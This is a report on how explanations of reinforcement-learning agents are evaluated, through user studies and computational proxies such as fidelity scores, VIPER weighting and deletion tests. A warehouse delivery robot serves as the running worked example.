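# Testing explanations of reinforcement-learning agents: user studies and computational proxies

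## Reinforcement-learning agents, their explanations and the ways to test them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers have used it to build agents that play games, drive cars and control robots. Most current agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's many parameters why the agent chose one action over another. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning work on this problem by developing explanation methods, which are procedures that produce information meant to make an agent's behaviour understandable to a person.

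Researchers use two methods to test whether this information helps people understand an agent better. Some run user studies, in which people receive explanations and the researchers record their answers, actions or opinions. Others use computational proxies, which are scores they calculate without participants and treat as a sign of an explanation's quality. User studies are less common. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) found them in only 12 of the 49 papers they reviewed.

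### A delivery robot

An imaginary robot carries parcels through a warehouse. Every second it receives a description of its situation, called the state, possibly as a camera image. The state covers the robot's position, the parcel's destination and the locations of shelves and people. The robot then picks an action: drive forward, turn left, turn right or wait. It then receives a new state and a number called the reward. The robot's designer has set the reward at 10 points for a delivery, minus 0.1 for every second that passes and minus 50 for a collision with a person. The robot's policy, usually written $\pi$, is the rule by which it picks an action in each state.

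Training pushes the policy towards a high return, the sum of all rewards still to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a delivery that takes 20 seconds and hits nobody has a return of 10 − 2 = 8.

The robot cannot predict with certainty whether somebody will step into its path, so it uses expected returns. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Suppose the robot reaches a junction. A left turn leads through aisle A, which takes 20 seconds, but a worker is picking goods there and the chance of a collision is 4%. A right turn leads through aisle B, which takes 35 seconds with a 0.5% chance of a collision.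 If a collision deducts points but does not stop the delivery, the left turn has an action value of 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 and the right turn has one of 10 − 3.5 − 0.25 = 6.25. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value turns right. In practice, it would have only estimates of these values, learned from experience, which can be wrong.

A supervisor watches the robot take the long way round and wants to know why. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that not every system needs an explanation, but that people need one when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, because a good score then does not guarantee good behaviour. The robot's reward is incomplete in this way. For instance, it includes no penalty for parking in front of a fire door.

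### What a person would learn from each kind of explanation

A saliency map is an image that marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's choice. One way to make it is to blur a patch of the camera image, run the policy again, record how much its output changes, and repeat this for every patch. Another is to use the network's internals to calculate how strongly the output responds to each pixel. At the junction, the supervisor would probably see a bright spot over the worker in aisle A. She would learn that this part of the image mattered but not why, because the same spot would appear whether the robot had learned to avoid people or orange vests.

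Saliency maps can still expose a fault in an agent. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) describe an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues modified the screens of Atari video games, adding pixels that showed an expert's likely next move. The agent played well, but the saliency maps revealed that it was relying on the hint. Milani and colleagues, who are more sceptical, point out that the conclusions people draw from saliency maps are highly subjective, and that many published claims rest on a story the researchers made up after looking at the map.

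A surrogate policy is a simpler model, often a decision tree, that imitates the agent. To build one for the robot, an engineer lets it drive, records each state together with the action it took, and fits a tree that predicts the action from the state. The supervisor could then read rules such as "if a person is within two metres ahead, wait; otherwise, if someone is in aisle A, turn right". The network still drives the robot, and the tree only resembles it. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the policy does or depends on. A tree fitted to data from ordinary shifts may be wrong about a situation that never came up in them. A larger tree can copy more of the behaviour, but it can be harder to follow. Gajcin and Dusparic report that in one Mario game deeper trees earned more reward but had longer decision paths. Some researchers skip the imitation step and train a tree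 as the policy itself, so that the supervisor reads the rules that steer the robot.

Reward decomposition splits an action's expected return into named parts. It rests on simple addition: if the reward is a sum of components, $R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$, the action value is a sum of the matching components, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$. For the junction the display would look like this:

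| Part of the expected return | Left, aisle A | Right, aisle B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 10 |
| Time | −2 | −3.5 |
| Collisions | −2 | −0.25 |
| Total, $Q(s,a)$ | 6 | 6.25 |

The supervisor sees that the robot gives up 1.5 points of time to save 1.75 points of expected collisions. If she thinks the robot is too timid or too bold, she knows which number to question. However, Milani and colleagues note that the designer has to split the reward before training starts, so this display can't be added to a robot that is already trained.

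A policy summary is a short selection of states or video clips that should convey how an agent behaves overall. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS by Amir and Amir, ranks states by how much hangs on the choice of action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

With only the two turnings to choose from, the junction scores 0.25. Suppose somebody steps out right in front of the robot when it is ten seconds from its destination. Driving on has a value of 10 − 1 − 50 = −41, and waiting, if it delays the robot by five seconds, has a value of 8.5, so that state scores 49.5. The supervisor would therefore see a reel of near misses and learn that the robot brakes for people, but the reel would leave out the choice of route that puzzled her. Milani and colleagues criticise such rankings in general for favouring extreme moments and doing little to show how the pieces of behaviour fit together.

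A counterfactual explanation gives a changed state or action that would have led to a different choice or outcome. At the junction, aisle A becomes the better choice once its collision chance drops below 3.5%. The explanation could therefore be a picture of the same scene with the worker a little further from the driving lane, and a message that the robot would then have turned left. It could also describe a changed action and its outcome, such as that the robot would have arrived 15 seconds sooner if it had turned left, but at eight times the risk. Gajcin and Dusparic want the changed state to be realistic and to differ from the real one in as few respects as possible. A picture with the worker standing inside a shelf would meet the 3.5% condition, but it would be unrealistic and unhelpful.

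The last kind of explanation is text, for example "Turned right because a person was in aisle A". A program can fill a fixed template with the robot's actual values, or a language generator can compose the sentence freely. Some generators learn from examples in which people explained why they would have acted as the agent did. They produce a human's reason for the action, which may have nothing to do with the policy. Milani and colleagues warn against these rationalisations because they can raise people's trust in an agent without giving them grounds for it. If the robot reacts to orange vests, the sentence about the person in aisle A is plausible and reassuring but wrong, and the robot may not turn for somebody in a grey jacket.

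Saliency maps, reward decompositions and counterfactuals of the kind just described are called local explanations because they explain one action in one state. Policy summaries and surrogate trees, which concern the policy as a whole, are called global explanations. The supervisor asking about aisle B needs a local explanation, while a safety officer deciding whether to let the robot into the building needs a global one. Researchers disagree about where surrogate trees belong. Gajcin and Dusparic count them as global, while Milani and colleagues put them among explanations of single actions. Saulières (2025), in a later survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classes them as explanations of the whole policy but grants that a reader can derive the reason for a single action from them. He also adds a third target of explanation, the sequence of steps. The classification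 matters for testing because a test in which people predict the robot's next move favours local explanations, while one in which they judge which of two robots is safer favours global ones.

### Why agents are harder to explain than classifiers

Most work on explainable AI deals with classifiers, systems that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. At any single step, an agent works much like a classifier, because its network takes in a state and outputs an action. Saliency maps, which researchers first developed for classifiers, therefore run on agents with little adjustment.

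The difficulty arises because an agent acts over time. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, stress that an agent is in its present state only because of what it did before, whereas a classifier can treat each photograph on its own. The reasons for an action may also include later events. When the robot turns right at the junction, it receives a reward of minus 0.1, the same as for turning left, and the delivery that justifies the turn comes 35 seconds later. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that an important action may bring no positive reward. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, carry it to the lock of the same colour and avoid slipping on ice. The agent's move to the right could be explained by the key it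 picked up earlier, the lock it has yet to reach, or a preference for speed over safety. A saliency map cannot mark any of these, because none is a feature of the current picture.

Agents also learn without being told the correct action. A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "cat". According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent instead receives only a reward after it acts, and that reward may be late, sparse or noisy. Dazeley and colleagues add that the people around an agent may not even know what it is trying to maximise.

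Test designers therefore need to distinguish what the agent will do from what it ought to do. Participants usually know the task and can work out the sensible action themselves. This lets them predict a good agent's behaviour even if the explanation was useless, but it misleads them when the agent is flawed. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), a study with 100 participants, had this problem. Its agents occasionally took actions that looked poor to a human who knew the goal, and the researchers suspected that this could make the behaviour harder to explain.

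### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the tests into three levels, and the field still uses their scheme. The most demanding is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. For the robot, the engineers who maintain it would look for faults in its policy, some with the explanation and some without, and the researcher would count the faults each group found. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing the results with how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task. Such experiments take up the time of scarce experts, but they measure whether the explanation serves its purpose.

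Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simplified task. They can be laypeople, who are cheaper and easier to find than experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three example tasks: choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the system's output from an explanation and an input, and working out what would have to change in the input for the output to change. In the robot's case, participants might see a junction and a decision tree and predict the next action. With four actions to choose from, random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, which is the baseline for any result. *ReShap* (2026), a method that produces interpretable policies for Atari agents, includes a prediction test in which participants see a game state and the interpretable policy and infer by hand what the agent will do. In a separate task, they watch pairs of clips and rate their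 trust in each agent on a five-point scale.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property that stands in for quality, such as the number of branches in the robot's surrogate tree, and shows that a new method scores better on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the class of models in question. They say it may also be appropriate when a method is not yet mature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

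How much these conditions permit depends on how strictly one reads them. Both sample experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim give for this level assume that someone has already run the human study. Validation on one task may also not apply to another. Evidence that people can follow a small tree for loan applications is weak evidence that they can follow one that steers a robot through thousands of steps. The condition about immature methods is even looser, since a method can remain immature for as long as nobody tests it on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that scores on proxies should reflect performance in real settings, and they listed as an open problem which proxies suit which applications. To find out, they proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, but conceded that it would be expensive to fill.

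### Two meanings of "objective"

Papers in this field use the word "objective" in two senses that nearly contradict each other. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reserves it for scores that need no human feedback: the agent's return and the explanation's fidelity and robustness, meaning whether the explanation stays stable when the input or the model changes slightly. The survey classifies everything that comes from people as "subjective", including how accurately users predict the agent's actions.

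Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define the two terms differently. By "objective" they mean measurements of what people do, such as how often they predict the next action or identify the agent's goal, how long they take, and how many points a human-agent team scores. By "subjective" they mean only what people report about themselves, such as confidence or a feeling of having understood. They consider such reports useful but insufficient, because an opinion about an explanation does not show that the explanation works. If 60 of 100 participants correctly predict that the robot will turn right, that result is subjective under the first definition but objective under Gyevnar and Towers's.

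This report uses three plain terms to avoid conflicting terminology. A computational proxy is a score that a researcher calculates without participants. A performance measure records what participants do, such as the share of the robot's actions they predict correctly. A self-report is what participants say about an explanation or themselves.

### Games, simulators and robots

Most of the evidence on explanations for reinforcement-learning agents comes from games, simulators and robots, often very simple ones. Gyevnar and Towers call toy problems and grid worlds a necessary first step and want the field to move on to environments closer to real use. They also mention the "agentic systems" that developers now build by training large neural networks with reinforcement learning, including language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Findings about older kinds of agent do not automatically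 apply to these systems. A questionnaire can list all four of the delivery robot's actions, but a language-model agent may act by writing a paragraph or a command, and Gyevnar and Towers already count a large set of actions as an obstacle to asking people to predict an agent's next action. Policy summaries suit tasks that people can watch, and Gajcin and Dusparic consider them unsuitable for agents such as personal assistants, whose work is not visual.

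## How many papers test explanations on people

Reviewers have published at least four counts of user studies in explainable reinforcement learning, which found them in 22% to 32% of papers. In the earliest, *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Wells and Bednarz found no test with users in 17 of their 25 papers, which leaves eight, or 32%. Milani and colleagues counted 12 of 49 in their 2022 preprint, and Towers and colleagues cite 16 of 74 from the longer version published in a journal in 2024. Saulières counted 55 of 238.

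| Review | Papers with a user study | Share | Where the papers came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells and Bednarz | 8 of 25 | 32% | Search of four databases, plus cited papers |
| Milani and colleagues, preprint | 12 of 49 | 24% | Sample drawn from 92 candidates |
| Milani and colleagues, journal version | 16 of 74 | 22% | Longer version of the same survey |
| Saulières | 55 of 238 | 23% | Twelve earlier surveys, cited papers and Google Scholar |

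Saulières's survey, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, is the newest and largest of these. He stopped collecting papers at 2024, so his figure leaves out the past two years. He also reports the same figure, 55 of 238, for papers with a user study and for papers that compare their explanations with other methods. Both figures may be right, but one could be a copying error.

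### Why the shares do not show a trend

The samples in the table don't show that user studies have become rarer, although reading it from top to bottom suggests they have. One reason is that the samples overlap. Greydanus and colleagues and Iyer and colleagues tested saliency maps on students, and Madumal and colleagues tested explanations of an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. All three papers are in both Wells and Bednarz's sample and Milani and colleagues' preprint. Saulières took many of his papers from twelve earlier surveys, including both of these reviews. The older papers in his total would hide much of any change in researchers' habits after 2022.

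The 32% is also based on only 25 papers, so one paper more or less changes it by four percentage points. Even if the 25 were a random sample of the field, the usual 95% interval for the true share would run from about 17% to 52%, which includes all the other figures. The count itself is also in some doubt, because Wells and Bednarz name nine papers in which people took part, although 25 minus 17 is eight. One of the nine is about DQNViz, a tool for inspecting agents. Its only testers were experts who had helped to develop it, so whether the paper includes a user study depends on the definition. With nine papers, the share would be 36%.

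The reviewers also used different criteria for including papers. Wells and Bednarz combined "reinforcement learning" with search terms such as "explainable", "visual analytics" and "human in the loop". The last term probably favours papers that involve people, and Wells and Bednarz classed seven of their 25 papers as being about human collaboration. Milani and colleagues included only published work on single agents whose developers named explainability or interpretability as a goal. They chose 49 papers they considered representative from the 92 that met their criteria. Saulières used broader criteria, accepting unpublished preprints and systems with several agents and setting no minimum number of citations.

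The four figures show that about two thirds to four fifths of the papers in each sample had no user study. To show a trend, somebody would have to apply the same rule to every year and count each year's papers separately.

### Which kinds of explanation reach participants

The overall share hides large differences between kinds of explanation. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies, most of them published between 2017 and the middle of 2022, and recorded for each whether it included a user study. The selection covers peer-reviewed work on single agents in which explainability was a purpose and more than a by-product. Bekkemoen remarks that most of the studies rely on functionally-grounded evaluation, the level that involves no people. Counting the entries for some of the main categories gives this picture:

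| Kind of method in Bekkemoen's tables | Entries | With a user study |
|---|---|---|
| Selections of important states or clips, made after training | 16 | 11 |
| Saliency maps and other feature rankings, made after training | 23 | 4 |
| Saliency maps and other feature rankings, built into the agent | 16 | 0 |
| Policies that are readable by design | 18 | 2 |
| Surrogate policies (first 11 of 34 entries only) | 11 | 1 |

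One entry combines saliency maps with a policy summary, so it appears in two rows. The top row covers slightly more than policy summaries because it includes work on the decisive steps of a single game. The last row covers only about a third of its category, and the remaining 23 surrogate policies could change the results.

Researchers who select states or clips to show people usually test how people interpret them. One of the five untested entries in that row is a conceptual framework by Amir and colleagues with no finished method to test, so 11 of the 15 methods were tested. Researchers who build readable policies rarely run such tests. The two exceptions are a decision-tree method by Silva and colleagues and a method by Trivedi and colleagues that writes policies as small programs. Among the 11 surrogates, only the causal graph that Madumal and colleagues used for their StarCraft II agent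 had a user study. The other ten are trees, programs, rule sets and formulas.

The likely reason is that the methods have different goals. Bekkemoen writes that methods for selecting important states should give people an accurate mental model of the agent, so that they can anticipate what it will do. It is hard to claim success without asking people. A surrogate policy should imitate the agent as well as possible, which a computer can measure. Its developers can report the tree's fidelity and the reward it earns, and assume it is readable. Researchers have little left to test on people if they accept Saulières's definition, which builds in this assumption by calling a policy inherently understandable when its form, such as a set of rules or an equation, makes it interpretable.

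The assumption is plausible for a tree with five branches but doubtful for one with five hundred. The same question applies to programs. Verma and colleagues described the policies their method produces as "human readable source code", but, as Wells and Bednarz point out, they had not tested how well users understood this code or whether it helped with debugging.

A method can become a standard without being tested on people. VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues, trains decision trees to imitate a neural-network agent, giving more weight to states in which a wrong action would be costly. Bekkemoen recommends it to people who want a detailed account of how an agent works, because many later studies have extended it or used it for comparison. The paper that introduced VIPER had no user study. Bekkemoen recommends HIGHLIGHTS, the policy summary method described earlier, on similar grounds, and the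 paper that introduced it did include a user study. Continued use by other researchers is a good sign that a method runs reliably and can be adapted, but it is weak evidence that the warehouse supervisor could read a VIPER tree and predict where her robot will turn.

These differences also affect the overall counts, because a review that includes many trees and programs will tend to report a lower share of user studies than one with many video summaries, even if the share within each specialty is the same in both. Saulières lists 88 works under interpretable policies, 54 of them readable by design and 34 surrogates. Wells and Bednarz place ten of their 25 papers under policy summarisation, although they use that term broadly and include some readable policies.

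### Faults in the existing studies

A paper can count as tested even if its test was very weak. Wells and Bednarz complain that some researchers published too little detail for readers to judge their experiments, omitting where the participants came from, how many there were, or whether they knew anything about machine learning. Wells and Bednarz cite a chapter by Pynadath and colleagues on teams of humans and robots, and two papers by Tabrez and co-authors on an agent that corrects people's mistakes in a Sudoku-like game.

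Such details matter because the number of participants varies widely. DQNViz had three experts. The two saliency-map studies had 31 and 40 students. Three other teams recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Ehsan and colleagues had groups of 60 and 65 people, Madumal and colleagues had 120, and Huang and colleagues had 191.

Suppose half the participants in a study see an explanation and half do not, and each person makes one prediction about the agent. Without the explanation 50% are right, and with it 70% are. With 40 participants, 20 in each group, this gap could easily be luck, since its standard error is about 15 percentage points. With 190 participants the standard error falls to about 7 points, and the same gap would be convincing. Asking each person many questions helps, but it cannot fully replace more people, because one person's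 answers tend to resemble each other. Three experts are too few for such a comparison, but they can still find faults in a tool and say which displays they would use, which is useful during development. If they helped build the tool, they already know what every display means, so their success with it is weak evidence that other people would succeed.

A large group of crowdworkers has a different weakness, since few of them will ever maintain or supervise a robot. Wells and Bednarz add that most of the papers with user studies presented explanations that only experts would find palatable. When students or crowdworkers do badly with such an explanation, the method may be poor, or it may have been tested on the wrong audience. Milani and colleagues therefore recommend taking participants' expertise into account. They also suggest measuring whether people can understand an explanation and how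 much mental effort it takes.

Their more serious objection is to studies that measure only whether people *believe* an explanation is useful, not whether it is useful and accurate. The four counts don't separate studies that collected only self-reports from those that measured performance, so the share of papers that measured what people can do with an explanation is probably lower than the share with a user study.

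The studies are also hard to compare. Bekkemoen criticises the lack of a standard form, which leaves readers unable to tell which of two methods did better. Researchers choose their own agent, task and questions, and they often use video games. Of the 25 papers in Wells and Bednarz's review, 16 used games and only two dealt with self-driving cars. Milani and colleagues propose shared benchmarks with the same environments and measures, and they consider human participants a necessary part of them. They knew of only one benchmark with a principled procedure for involving people, and it was about how agents learn tasks with hard-to-define goals, not about explanations. Some studies do compare methods directly. Saulières describes a user study by Pierson and colleagues that compared several ways of explaining a policy, including HIGHLIGHTS, graphs of the agent's behaviour, and combinations of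 these with saliency maps.

### Explainable AI as a whole

Reinforcement learning is not unusual in this respect. Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences and found that about one in five evaluated them with users. That is close to the 22% to 24% in the larger samples above. Suh and colleagues (2025) reported a share roughly thirty times smaller in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

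Both results can be correct because they count different sets of papers. Suh and colleagues started with 18,254 papers that contained keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 of these also had terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of the 253 reported a human study. Those 128 papers are 51% of the 253 but only 0.7% of the 18,254. The larger set includes many papers that merely mention explainability, or that apply an existing method to new data and have no explanation method of their own to validate. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, which a reader would expect to contain a test.

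Wells and Bednarz's search for their review of explainable reinforcement learning returned 404 papers. They judged 69 relevant from the titles and abstracts, kept 20 after reading them in full, and added five from the reference lists of papers already in the review. Dividing their eight user studies by the 404 search results would give 2%. This would be misleading, because many of the discarded papers used reinforcement learning for something else or mentioned it only in passing, and nobody had checked them for user studies. A very large automated search can also miss user studies, because researchers may describe their experiments in unexpected words.

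About one in five is the better estimate of how often a new explanation method comes with a test on people. The 0.7% figure measures the amount of human evidence in the whole literature that uses explainability terms.

### Why researchers leave people out

The best-documented reason for not testing explanations on people is that it takes time and money. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that even simple experiments with people require these resources, both to run and to get the necessary approvals, such as a university ethics board's. They thought this could exceed a machine-learning researcher's resources. Bekkemoen also calls such evaluations costly but still recommends more of them.

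Other explanations are reasonable conjectures. A good user study requires skills in experimental design, recruitment and statistics that many computer scientists never had to learn. The missing recruitment details fit this explanation, but page limits could also account for them. Publication incentives may also matter. If machine-learning conference referees accept a table of computed scores, a team that spends three months on a user study gains little and risks an unfavourable result. None of the reviews tested this idea. A future study could compare acceptance rates for similar papers with and without user studies, or ask researchers why they decided against one.

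Some papers also have good reasons not to test explanations on people. A paper on a theoretical framework has nothing to show participants, and a new algorithm may still be too slow or unreliable to be worth their time. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for such cases, but Saulières argues that every method should have at least one user study because people are the consumers of these explanations. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the requirement applies to a method over its lifetime rather than to each paper about it. A first paper could then rely on computed scores, but a user study would have to follow.

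### What happened to the untested methods

The counts cover papers, but a method can be tested in a later paper by somebody else. Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced reward decomposition charts for reinforcement-learning agents in 2019 without a user study, and Anderson and colleagues tested such charts on people the same year. The first paper counts as untested even though its method has been tested. The share of methods tested on people is therefore somewhat higher than the share of papers that include such a test, but nobody has worked out by how much.

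The counts also show only that a study took place, not its result. For example, Huber and colleagues added saliency maps to policy summaries, but according to Bekkemoen, this did not significantly improve people's understanding in most situations. Reviewers still count that paper among those that tested a method on people.

It is therefore unknown whether the untested methods fail. Results for the tested methods don't answer this question, because the two groups contain different kinds of explanation. Clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS may help people compare two agents, for example, but that doesn't show whether people can follow a decision tree or a page of code. Researchers may also be more willing to test methods they expect to do well. A study of whether the untested methods fail would need to take a sample of them, give each one to participants who resemble its intended users, and compare their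 performance with performance in a control condition.

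## Tests that need no people

A researcher can test an explanation without participants by comparing it with the agent's behavior. The agent is a program, so the researcher can run it thousands of times, hide parts of its input or make it act at random, and record what happens. Most computational proxies are based on such experiments.

Developers of readable agents most often report a score that measures the agent rather than the explanation. Qing and colleagues list 21 methods for building agents with readable policies, such as decision trees and small programs, and note the evidence each paper offers. All 21 papers report the agent's return. Only one reports a fidelity score, and one a robustness test. A high return shows that the readable agent still does its job, but it doesn't measure whether people can read the policy.

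### How often a surrogate agrees with the agent

To test a surrogate policy, a researcher collects a set of states, gives each one to both the agent and the surrogate, and counts how often they choose the same action. With $\pi$ for the agent's policy, $\hat{\pi}$ for the surrogate and $N$ for the number of states, the fidelity score is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \mathbb{1}[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)]$$

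The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses this formula to compare readable policies with the agents they imitate in games such as Ms. Pac-Man.

Suppose an engineer tests a decision tree for the delivery robot on 1,000 states and finds that it agrees with the robot in 970 of them. A person is nearby in 40 of the 1,000 states, and the tree agrees with the robot in only 10 of those.

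| States | Total weight | Weight where the tree agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody nearby | 960 | 960 | 100% |
| Person nearby | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All states, counted equally | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |
| All states, those near people counted 50 times | 2,960 | 1,460 | 49% |

A supervisor who used this tree to predict what the robot does near people would be wrong three times out of four, although the tree's fidelity is 97%. The last row gives each state a weight $w(s)$ and divides the weight of the matching states by the total weight:

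$$F_w = \frac{\sum_s w(s)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)]}{\sum_s w(s)} = \frac{960 + 50 \times 10}{960 + 50 \times 40} \approx 0.49$$

The factor of 50 is the engineer's judgement of how much worse an error is near a person. A larger factor would push the score closer to 25%.

The score also depends on where the states come from. If they all come from trips the robot drove itself, they include only situations the robot gets into. At this level of agreement, a tree driving in its place would make a mistake about every 33 seconds. A mistake could take it to a corner of the warehouse that the robot never visits, where nobody has compared the two.

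### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

VIPER, the tree-training method mentioned earlier, takes its weights from the agent's action values. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, start with the cost of a single action by the surrogate:

$$\ell(s) = V(s) - Q(s, \hat{\pi}(s))$$

$V(s)$ is the expected return if the agent acts as usual. $Q(s, \hat{\pi}(s))$ is the expected return if the surrogate chooses this one action and the agent then takes over again. The difference is 0.25 points if the tree turns left at the junction where the robot would turn right, and 49.5 points if it drives on when somebody steps out in front of the robot. Bastani and colleagues prove that, on average, the sum of these differences over an episode in which the surrogate acts equals the return it loses compared with the agent.

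VIPER builds its tree in rounds. In the first round the agent acts, and VIPER records each state and the agent's action. It then samples states from this record with probability proportional to $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, the expected return lost by taking the worst action in that state, and fits a tree to the sample. In later rounds the tree acts, and VIPER adds each state it reaches to the record, along with the action the agent would take there, before sampling and fitting again. The tree therefore also learns what to do after its own mistakes. VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in a validation test.

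For an agent that always takes the action with the highest value, this weight equals the number HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. The near miss has a weight of 49.5 and the junction has a weight of 0.25, so VIPER would select the near miss 198 times as often. VIPER uses these weights to train a tree, but an engineer could also use them in $F_w$ to test one.

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a small problem in which choosing a policy by unweighted agreement, $F$, selects one that earns nothing. That policy always moves left, and the share of states in which it differs from the agent's policy shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. A policy that always moves right earns almost as much as the agent, but the share of states in which it differs does not shrink.

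Researchers can also measure the lost return directly, by letting the agent and the surrogate each act for many episodes and subtracting the average returns. This catches rare errors that lose a lot of return, if they occur during the test. It can miss differences that don't affect the return but matter to a reader. If the collision chance in aisle A falls to 3.5%, both turns at the junction are worth 6.25 points. A tree that always turns left then loses no return, but a supervisor who reads it will look for the robot in aisle A when it is in aisle B. A surrogate that could replace the agent without losing return may therefore still describe it badly, which researchers can check by measuring agreement.

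Bastani and colleagues wanted to replace the agent with a controller whose safety a computer could verify. They produced decision trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that played the video game Pong perfectly from a list of object positions. In a simplified version of Pong, their verification program found a starting position from which the tree would lose, and they fixed the fault by making the paddle slightly longer. A tree that controls the system has no fidelity problem, because it is the policy, but that doesn't show that people can read it.

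### Size as a stand-in for simplicity

Researchers who measure a tree's simplicity without a user study usually count its nodes or levels. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compares trees by how well they perform for their size. VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of an older imitation method, but the paper finds that they still don't offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the more basic objection that a person cannot do a deep tree's calculations unaided, even though they can always look up the rules that led to an action in a VIPER tree. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler et al., 2025) uses a policy's size and the time needed to work through it as stand-ins for simplicity.

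A large tree can still take little time to follow. A balanced tree with 999 nodes has 500 endings but reaches each of them after about nine yes-or-no questions. A supervisor who wants the reason for one turn must follow about nine questions, which is tedious but possible. A safety officer who wants to know everything the robot might do must read all 999 nodes. Path length is therefore a better guide to the supervisor's work, while the number of nodes is a better guide to the officer's.

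Neither number takes account of what the questions are about. "Is a person within two metres?" and "Is pixel 4,071 brighter than 0.38?" each count as one node, and a computer takes about the same time to answer both. A policy's running time is therefore only a rough substitute for the time a person needs to read it. *SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* measured reading time by timing 30 people trained in reinforcement learning while they worked out a tree's action, which makes it a user study.

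### Hiding what a saliency map marks

A saliency map has no actions of its own to compare with the agent's, so researchers test it by removing parts of the input. In a deletion test, the researcher hides parts of the image one at a time, from most to least salient, and records after each step how strongly the network still favours its original action. A sharp early drop means the map marked parts the network depends on. In an insertion test, the researcher starts with a blank or blurred image, restores the most salient parts first, and checks how soon the original action returns.

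Suppose the robot's network gives turning right a probability of 90% at the junction, and the saliency map marks five patches over the worker. If blurring those five patches lowers the probability to 30%, while blurring five random patches lowers it only to 88%, the marked patches contain something the network uses.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of this test that uses the agent's performance instead of a probability. The researcher removes a fixed number of the pixels or states that the explanation marks as critical and measures how much worse the agent does. Removing the same number of non-critical ones should make little difference. The number has to be the same for every method compared, since removing more of the input would usually do more damage whichever parts were marked.

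A weakness of these tests is that whatever covers part of an image can itself affect the network's output. The network may respond to a black rectangle over the worker as it would to a shelf, and the robot may change course to avoid it. The researcher would then take the change of course as evidence that the map is accurate, when the rectangle caused it. A blurred patch is less conspicuous, but the training images probably contained none of those either, so the network's response to one may reveal little about how it treats ordinary images.

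### XRL-Bench

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, combined several such tests into a benchmark for methods that rate how much each part of a state matters. It includes six games. In four of them the state is a list of numbers, from 4 in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, to 520 in the commercial basketball game Dunk City Dynasty. In Breakout and Pong the state is an image. The benchmark comes with trained agents, records of their play and five scores:

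| Score | What the researcher does | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | Sets the important features to zero and counts how often the agent's action stays the same | Low |
| AUM | Does the same with the unimportant features | High |
| PGI | Adds a little random noise to the important features and measures how much the agent's output changes | High |
| PGU | Does the same with the unimportant features | Low |
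| RIS | Changes the input slightly and finds the largest relative change in the explanation for a given relative change in the input | Low |

The first four scores measure fidelity and the last measures stability. For the fidelity scores, Xiong and colleagues repeat the test with different numbers of features and combine the results, so that a method cannot score well merely because of a convenient cut-off.

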